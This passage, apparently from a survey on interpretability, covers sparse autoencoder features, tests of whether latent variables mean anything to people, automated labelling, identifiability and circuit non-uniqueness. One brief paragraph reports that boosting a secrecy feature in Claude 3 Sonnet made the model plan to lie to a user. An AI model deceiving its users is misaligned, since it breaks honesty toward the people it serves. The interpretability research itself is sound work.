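| 2, 2, 0 | (1, 1.73) | 1.8, 1.8, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

When two features are active, they partly cancel out, and the encoder outputs only half of each. Doubling its weights would correct the second row but change the first to 4, 0, 0. The encoder could be right in every case only if the weights for feature 1 did not respond to feature 2 or feature 3, and in two dimensions only weights of zero do that. A step-by-step search avoids this problem because it can adjust each value based on the others, much as explaining away requires.

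In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that any encoder of this kind must have an amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, even when the activations contain enough information to recover every feature. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is, so they also measured it on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. The average correlation with the true feature strengths was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE.

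It is less clear that closing the gap makes features easier to understand. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and had GPT-4o label 500 features from each. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each label to predict which text would activate the feature. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for features from an encoder with an extra layer, and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. Sparse coding also had the largest reconstruction error of the three, and the researchers think they hadn't tuned it well, so this wasn't a fair test of more exact inference.

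The most important difference is that QMR-DT models how diseases cause symptoms, while an SAE models only how a list of activations could arise as a sum of features. The network actually computes those activations from the previous layer, which isn't part of the SAE's input. Templeton and colleagues admit that they lack an objective standard for a correct dictionary and that the loss is only a stand-in for what they want. They also suspect that the network spreads many features over several layers, in which case no dictionary for a single layer can capture them fully.

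Overlapping directions also make it hard to work out from the weights how features affect one another. If a later neuron in the example has weights of (1, 0) to respond to feature 1, it automatically also has an effective weight of −0.5 on features 2 and 3. A list of the connections between features would include all three, although only the first has a purpose. A real network could have vast numbers of such accidental connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them a central issue in moving from explaining single outputs to explaining how a model works in general.

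A feature's label can also lead readers to infer more than its value supports. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for deception and for secrecy, and setting the secrecy feature to a high value made the model plan to lie to a user. Yet a feature for lying can be active when the model is only reading a story about a liar. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and a high value doesn't establish which of these applies.

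## How is it tested whether a latent variable means anything to people?

The label on a latent variable is a guess about what the variable responds to. For years, researchers judged topic models by how well the models predicted new documents, and assumed that the topics made sense to readers. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, were the first to test this assumption in experiments with people.

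### Finding the intruder

In their word intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth is an intruder, which is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick "apple", because the others are all animals. If a topic has no clear theme, people have to guess. The topic's score is called model precision:

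model precision = number of people who pick the intruder / number of people asked

Eight people judged each topic, and the precision was the fraction who found the intruder, so six correct answers would give 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.17 on average. One topic learned from New York Times articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words, so the precision was at most 0.125.

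Their topic intrusion test checks whether a model assigns sensible topics to a document. A person reads the title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each represented by eight words, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Three are the topics with the most weight in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, is a random topic with little weight. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's weight to the chosen topic's weight, so finding the intruder scores 0. If the intruder has a weight of 0.01 and the person picks a topic with a weight of 0.2, the score is log(0.05), or about −3. People largely agreed with the model about Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but much less about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

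Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing makes no assumptions about how a document mixes topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation treats topics as nearly independent, while the correlated topic model learns which ones tend to occur together. The correlated model gave new documents the highest probability in three of the six comparisons, more than either other model, but its topics generally scored worst in the tests with people. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower precision. The researchers concluded that topics may become less useful to people as they become finer.

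This is worrying for a model with a million variables, but the evidence is limited. In the correlated model, an intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one under test, which makes it harder to spot. The largest models had only 150 topics, while PHIL has 1.4 million clusters. The researchers also removed all names from the articles, because the names required too much general knowledge from participants in early trials. Many of PHIL's clusters consist largely of names, such as "palo-alto menlo-park restaurant", so a fair test would need people who know the area.

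### Replacing people with a formula

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most developers of topic models switched to automatic coherence scores. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large collection of text. For two words a and b, it is:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

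P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and both occur in 0.5%, the score is log(50)/log(200), or about 0.74.

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that presented new neural topic models and claimed better topics. None had systematically tested the topics on people. The researchers then compared two neural models with a classic one, using at least 15 people per topic. They calculated that the eight people in the 2009 study were too few to compare models reliably.

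One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automatic measure. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics, but they gave the classic model's topics higher ratings. In further comparisons between random sets of topics, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI matched no meaningful difference in the human scores. Even with the best automatic measure, this happened about a fifth of the time.

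Automatic scores favour obscure topics. A topic of abbreviations from company results, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr", had a very high NPMI, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. People's judgments can be misleading too. Only 23% found the intruder, the word that didn't belong, in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", although these words appear together in the newspaper's property listings. A low score from people can therefore mean that they don't know the subject.

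Language models may substitute for human judges better than word counts do. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose keywords for each document and compared them with the words a topic model would produce for it. This comparison tests the topics together with their assignment to documents, and its results were consistent with human judgments.

### The same test for features

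In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the intruder test to SAE features. They used short passages instead of single words because a feature's response can depend on context. Four of the five passages activate the feature, and the tokens where it is active are marked. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate the feature and has random tokens marked.

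The two researchers took the test themselves, on 56 features from a small language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored over 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model. The test needs no label, so a feature can pass even if people can't put its pattern into words. But the people who designed a test aren't typical readers, and 56 features is a small sample.

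Features were harder to understand when they were only weakly active. The researchers found 78% of the intruders when the other passages activated the feature most strongly. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one at a different strength. A language model found a very weak activation among very strong ones 51% of the time, so weakly and strongly activating passages often differed recognisably. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore not fit the weak ones.

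### How software labels a feature

Nobody can run such tests by hand on millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a system that writes and scores labels automatically, and used it on millions of features from several models. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
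2. Show a language model 40 passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model this description and new passages, and ask it which ones activate the feature. The more often it is right, the higher the label's score.

For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "will return" and "circle back". The language model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer given this description should accept a passage about people who had to retreat and reject one about frozen pizzas.

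The last step has several versions. In detection, the scorer judges whole passages. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on every token, which costs at least five times as much. People's ratings of the descriptions of 81 features correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

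The labels depend on which passages the language model is given. It tends to write precise labels that miss weaker cases when it is given only the passages with the strongest activations, and its labels can be too broad when it is given the whole range. Rare features may get no label. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the system had no examples to describe.

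*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used this system on 540 features that each respond mainly to one language. Labelling and scoring them cost about $50. The median detection accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the scorer predicted that a feature was active, it was right 85% of the time, but it missed 36% of the cases when the feature was active. Some labels were also very vague. The label for one English feature lists idioms, filler words, pronouns, conjunctions and much else, which amounts to little more than "conversational English".

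*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces prose labels with a small formal language. A description can refer to an exact string, any form of a word or a category such as colours, and can limit the match to a certain context. For instance, it can describe a feature as responding to any form of "expect" followed by "to". These descriptions were about as accurate as prose and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. Given different examples of the same feature, the system produced an identical description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the prose methods. This consistency makes it easier to notice when two features do the same thing.

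Boggust and colleagues also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts. Each expert read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a similar one that should not. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model. For 9 of 12 features, people did at least as well with the formal descriptions as with prose. This is better evidence than the ratings in Sevilla and colleagues' study of Bayesian network explanations, because it checks people's predictions instead of asking whether they feel they understand. However, the researchers chose features with accurate descriptions, so the study doesn't show how often descriptions are good enough for people to make these predictions.

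### What 34 million labels would cost

The table applies these studies' prices to the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Task | Price | Source of the price | Cost for the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing labels | $200 per million | Paulo and colleagues | $6,700 |
| Fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B | $676 per 100,000 | Paulo and colleagues | $227,000 |
| Writing labels and scoring them in two ways | $50 per 540 | Andrylie and colleagues | $3.1 million |
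| Simulation with Claude Sonnet 3.5, one token at a time | $219,100 per 100,000 | Paulo and colleagues | $73.5 million |

The cost would be about a third of these figures, because 65% of the features are dead and have no activating passages to show. Scoring the labels still costs many times more than writing them. Money is not the main obstacle, because a company that can afford to train a large language model could pay for most of these options.

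Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If 90% of the labels were right, about 3.4 million would be wrong, or 1.2 million counting only live features. Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, so a reader would see up to 30 wrong labels per token. If the errors were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all the labels in an explanation relying on ten features were right. Someone could check 1,000 random labels in about 17 hours, at a minute each, and estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, but they still wouldn't know which of the other labels were wrong.

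The 90% is only an assumption, and it isn't comparable to the 75% detection accuracy above, which is the share of passages a scorer classifies correctly using a typical label. A label can be roughly right even if the scorer misclassifies a quarter of the passages, so someone has to decide how many mistakes make a label wrong.

### Controls that should fail

A high test score is weak evidence that a label is meaningful if a method that ignores the label can also score highly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a case on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features and their labels. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small, 91% of the activating passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A simple rule could therefore ignore the label and the passage and answer "yes" whenever the middle token was marked.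 It was 98% accurate, compared with 84% for the language models that had read the labels.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the system's code. In the few cases where the rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they probably weren't using this shortcut. The labels also contain information. When Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points, a model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the true activations if it saw the right labels, and at 0.01 if Chen shuffled them. Comparing a score with the score for shuffled labels is a simple way to see how much the labels contribute.

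In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies of these models with random weights. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random copies were about as high as those for the trained network, even though a random network has learned nothing. The gap was larger for small models.

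This is probably because a random network still gives similar activations each time it receives the same word, and an SAE can turn this regularity into a feature. When the researchers removed the regularity by replacing each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few particular tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks were less tied to single tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained networks. For example, it would be hard to explain how a random network could produce Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. But a dictionary's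 high average score is not evidence that its features reflect anything the network has learned.

Another test keeps the trained network and randomises parts of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These SAEs got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. An SAE can therefore have readable features and reconstruct the data well while missing most of the variables that produced the data.

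### What people make of vision features

The largest of these studies of people's understanding of SAE features is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), in which 377 people gave about 13,400 usable answers about features from six vision models. They saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new picture or described the feature in their own words.

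Participants scored 86 at locating the features of a model trained to classify labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They scored between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of the same size, and their descriptions of these models' features were also less consistent. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the newer models, yet they agreed least about what these features meant, so feeling that one understands a feature is poor evidence that it has a clear meaning.

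People did better with models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. A model's performance on standard vision tasks was not significantly related to how understandable its features were, but with only six models, the study could easily have missed a relationship.

The researchers also found a flaw in earlier tests, in which people chose which of two new pictures activated a unit. They replaced the helpful examples with pictures that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but were right 60% of the time for one network, apparently because they could rule out the wrong picture. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of two networks. Paulo and Belrose's test may have a similar weakness, since randomly marked tokens might look odd even to someone who doesn't understand the feature.

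Automatic scores for vision features need the same caution as those for text. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard interpretability measures for vision SAEs do not correlate with one another. A score based on image captions did match people's judgments in a user study.

### Whether the model uses the variable

A variable can get a perfect score without affecting the model's output. Suppose an engineer adds a neuron that is active exactly when a text mentions dogs, but connects its output to nothing. People would find the intruder every time, and the label "dogs" would predict the neuron's activations perfectly, but deleting the neuron would not change the model's output.

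The tests above compare a variable with the model's input, so they don't show whether the model uses the variable. To find that out, someone has to change the variable and see what happens to the output, as Templeton and colleagues did with the code error feature. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the features that a mathematical estimate ranked as most important for classifying each picture.

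Conversely, a variable can matter even if its label gets a low score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple description of the input predicts when the feature is active, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore developed another score, which measures how well a description accounts for the text the model writes when someone activates the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure on average, so filtering out features with poor labels could remove some that are easy to understand from their effects.

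Showing that the model uses a variable is easier for PHIL than for an SAE. PHIL's clusters are part of its own calculations, and the noisy-OR rule specifies how much an active cluster raises the probability of each word it links to. An SAE is separate from the original model, which computes its output without it.

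## Would another training run find the same variables?

Training usually starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different latent variables. If many sets of variables fit equally well, it is unclear why any one set should count as the model's own, even if its variables have accurate labels and affect the output.

Latent variables are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling. A lack of identifiability has different consequences in the two traditions. Retraining PHIL, Google's network of 1.4 million clusters, would produce a new model, and the new clusters would be that model's actual variables even if they differed from the original ones. A second sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the same neural network as the first, so if their dictionaries differ, they can't both be the complete list of the network's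 variables.

### Relabelling and rotation

The mildest form of the problem only affects names. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that the ratio of forehead to body length in female shore crabs had a lopsided distribution, and suspected that the population was splitting in two. The statistician Karl Pearson then described the ratios as a mixture of two bell curves. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, recounts this history and gives the general formula, which for two groups is:

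p(y) = η₁ f(y | θ₁) + η₂ f(y | θ₂)

Here η₁ is the share of crabs in group 1, and θ₁ contains that group's mean and spread. The latent variable is each crab's group.

Suppose 60% of the crabs have a mean ratio of 0.64 and 40% have a mean ratio of 0.66. Either group could be called "group 1", and the formula would give the same curve. A program that draws samples from the posterior may therefore switch between the two namings, which statisticians call label switching. Averaging over both namings gives each group an estimated mean of 0.65, which is wrong for both. With m interchangeable groups, the posterior has m! equivalent peaks, as *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) notes. With as many groups as PHIL has clusters, m! would have almost eight million digits.

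The usual remedy for label switching is to relabel the samples afterwards. Green argues that it shouldn't count as a lack of identifiability, because the group numbers are only notation. We can still learn from the data that one group has 60% of the crabs and a mean of 0.64.

Other mixtures have ambiguities that relabelling can't fix. Suppose each shopper in the earlier cold-drinks example had bought only one drink. Two equal groups that choose cold drinks 90% and 10% of the time would then produce the same data as a single group that chooses them 50% of the time.

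Factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, has a similar problem. Without noise, the model is x = Wz. Here x is the list of scores, W is a table of weights, and z is a list of independent latent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The scores are then Gaussian too, and their distribution depends only on their covariances, which are WWᵀ. Any rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so replacing W by WR changes nothing:

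(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

For example, suppose a reading score equals verbal ability, z₁, and an arithmetic score equals numerical ability, z₂. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = 0.71(z₁ + z₂), v = 0.71(z₂ − z₁)

The reading score is now 0.71(u − v) and the arithmetic score is 0.71(u + v). We could call u "general ability" and v "a leaning towards numbers". Since u and v are again independent standard Gaussians, we couldn't tell from any number of test results whether students have two separate abilities or a general ability and a leaning. Rotating by any other angle gives another pair of variables that fits equally well.

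A sparse prior removes most of this freedom. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are instead features of a text, each independently active 10% of the time with a strength of 1. The table compares the two descriptions using the SAE's sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values.

| Active features | How often | Penalty for z₁ and z₂ | Penalty for u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 18% | 1 | 1.41 |
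| Both | 1% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The original variables now have the lower penalty. The rotated variables also aren't independent any more, because whenever exactly one feature is active, u and v are both active with the same size. Only the order and signs of the variables are still undetermined, and an SAE fixes the signs by allowing no negative values. But if both features were active together more than about 0.7 times as often as exactly one was, the rotated variables would have the lower penalty, even though they mix the two features.

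Psychologists have long chosen rotations with varimax, a method that selects for factors with a few large weights and many small ones. Many statisticians considered the choice arbitrary. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, proved that varimax can recover the true factors if they have heavier tails than a Gaussian, as sparse factors do. Researchers can check this condition in their data. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), the guarantee requires more data the closer the factors are to Gaussian.

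### What flexible models need

Sparsity helps in these examples because x is a linear function of z. Finding the same variables again is much harder when a neural network generates the data from the latent variables, as in a variational autoencoder. This model learns both to infer latent variables and to generate data from them. Researchers hoped such models would learn "disentangled" variables, each corresponding to one real factor such as an object's colour or position.

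*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proves that unlabeled data cannot identify the independent variables that generated them without further assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of independent continuous latent variables, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on all the old ones. One way to construct such a set is to stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate them all together, and then undo the stretching. A flexible network can reverse these steps before it generates any data, so both sets can produce the same data.

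They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, which sets the random starting values. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. The theorem doesn't rule out that real data has structure a suitable method could use, but these six methods didn't use such structure reliably.

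Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from mixtures of them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that extra information can make this possible even for nonlinear mixtures. The model needs another observed variable, such as a class label or the time of each measurement, that changes the distribution of the latent variables.

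Suppose the students come from two schools, and verbal ability varies more than numerical ability in the first and less in the second. General ability and the leaning towards numbers are then negatively correlated in the first school and positively correlated in the second. Only verbal and numerical ability are independent in both, so someone who knows which school each student attends can rule out the rotated description.

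Khemakhem and colleagues proved that, if the distributions differ enough, the data determine the latent variables except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. But their result requires at least as many observed variables as latent ones, so it doesn't cover an SAE with millions of features for a few thousand activations.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

SAEs describe activations as linear sums of sparse features, so they have the two properties that helped in the rotation example. But they have more features than the activations have dimensions, their reconstructions are imperfect, and different training runs can reach different solutions.

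Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much this matters by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed. The researchers then paired features across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction were both paired with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees).

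Only 42% of the features were shared across training runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Yet the feature matched with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. So a good label doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature, and a single run probably misses many readable ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

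*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%, because the study used a different model and compared only decoder directions.

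Removing the stable features also did far more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words. The removal results are reassuring for someone who wants to explain typical outputs, but less so for someone looking for rare behaviour, because the unstable features were active less often.

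Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many features are unstable because of the same rotational freedom as in factor analysis. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found roughly the right plane but divided it up differently from run to run. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also covered much the same part of the activation space, but that part had an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so it was far less confined than a plane. The researchers don't claim that rotational freedom explains every unstable feature.

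Stability was also better than automatic label scores at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. In SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many had high label scores.

### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

More training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by combining runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the result. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

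Stability also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

Even if two runs produce the same dictionary, they may assign different feature strengths to the same input. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, two different sets of feature strengths gave the same activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not always determine which features are active on a given input.

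They also prove that the dictionary and the active features are nearly unique under three conditions. The reconstruction must be accurate, the directions of features active on the same or different inputs must be close enough to right angles to each other, and features must occur in varied combinations. They changed the SAE to fit these conditions better by allowing negative feature values, penalising overlap between directions and adding steps to the encoder.

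With this method, two runs on artificial data with 4,096 known features agreed on nearly all active features, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs agreed on few. On Pythia 160M, where each token had 40 active features, two ordinary SAEs agreed on about 23 of them. Allowing negative values raised this to about 31, but the full version, which had done best on the artificial data, agreed on only about 22. The full version also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so Nelson and colleagues blame the training process more than the encoder's design. Although SAEs have been proven capable of being nearly identifiable, none has yet come close on a real language model.

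### Dictionaries of different sizes

The features a dictionary learns also depend on its size, as the San Francisco example of feature splitting showed. If larger dictionaries only split features more finely, they might eventually reach the smallest meaningful units.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units cannot be broken into smaller ones), and argue that SAEs do not find such a set. To test completeness, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart in an SAE half the size.

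"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features could be broken down into simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a first SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". These sums explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't show that the Einstein feature consists entirely of those parts.

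The researchers attribute such combinations to the pressure for sparsity. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The features in a larger dictionary can therefore be less atomic than those in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

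*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the idea of basic units. It proves that if activations are sparse sums of features, and the features occur in enough combinations, the most economical exact dictionary is unique. No other dictionary can describe every input with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs. The paper also proves that, under further conditions, imperfect dictionaries recover more of the true features as they grow, starting with the most common.

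In tests on two models that turn whole texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method whose directions depend heavily on the data, the overlap was at most 15%.

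Some features that disappeared through splitting also came back. As the dictionaries grew, a feature for words beginning with "a" gave way to narrower ones such as "ab" and "ap", then returned in the largest dictionaries. It didn't disappear when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features.

This may explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 SAEs averaged 35 to 44 active features at every dictionary size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. With so few active features, a large dictionary is more likely to combine "blue" and "square". But the two groups also studied different kinds of model, and the 30% of directions that did not persist still need an explanation.

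None of these experiments used dictionaries with millions of features. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features common to different training runs fell as dictionaries grew, but Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that larger dictionaries should recover more true features. Both could be right if larger dictionaries add some stable features and many more rare, unstable ones.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

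Explanations in terms of circuits (groups of connected components) have a similar problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

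The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as logical steps that matched its neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. A set of neurons counted as a match only if it responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They still found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network, including perfect matches for both. Interventions are much better evidence than correlations, but they may not single out one explanation.

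These numbers partly reflect how lenient the first test is. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the full network relies on other neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations per task, so large language models might be less ambiguous than these small networks.

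Size alone doesn't seem to help, though. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer had five neurons instead of two. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### When several descriptions can be right

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be true. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

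The comparison with maps works well for feature splitting. One San Francisco feature and eleven narrower ones can both be accurate, at different levels of detail. It also works for unstable features that span the same plane, which are like two maps of one place with grids at different angles.

It works less well when two explanations imply different causal effects. "Verbal and numerical ability" and "general ability and a leaning towards numbers" fit the same test scores, but they predict different effects for a reading course that changes only one variable. The course could raise reading scores alone under the first description, but under the second it would also change arithmetic scores, whichever variable it changed. Similarly, one circuit may predict that removing a certain neuron would change the output, while another predicts that it would not. An experiment can settle the question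 and show that at least one of the explanations is wrong.

Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on the task. Someone using a dictionary to search for interesting behaviour can follow up any promising feature, even if another run would have missed it. Steering doesn't require uniqueness either, if the feature has the intended effect when tested. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would still work if a second SAE had no such feature.

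Uniqueness matters much more for claims about everything a model contains. Counting a model's concepts, or comparing two models by listing the features only one of them has, makes little sense if two dictionaries for the same model differ almost as much as dictionaries for different models. Nor does it make sense to conclude that a model has no representation of deception because no label mentions it. Training several dictionaries reduces the risk of missing some features. Five dictionaries have a 97% chance of including a feature at least once if it appears in half of all runs, but only a 23% chance if it appears in 5% of them.

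## How much of a network must be read to explain one answer, and in which units?

Explaining one answer takes far less reading than describing a whole model, because few variables matter in any one case. For example, PHIL matched only eight clusters to the search "palo alto restaurants". In both the Bayesian and neural-network traditions, this is the main reason to hope that people can inspect a model with millions of variables.

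In a Bayesian network, we can sometimes leave a variable out of an explanation because the graph alone proves it irrelevant. For example, once we know whether it rained and whether the sprinkler was on, knowing whether it was cloudy doesn't help us predict whether the grass is wet. Neural networks seldom allow such proofs, because almost every neuron has at least a slight effect on almost every answer. Researchers have to measure the effects to decide which are large enough to matter, and they disagree about whether to measure the effects of features or of the network's own neurons.

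### Building an attribution graph

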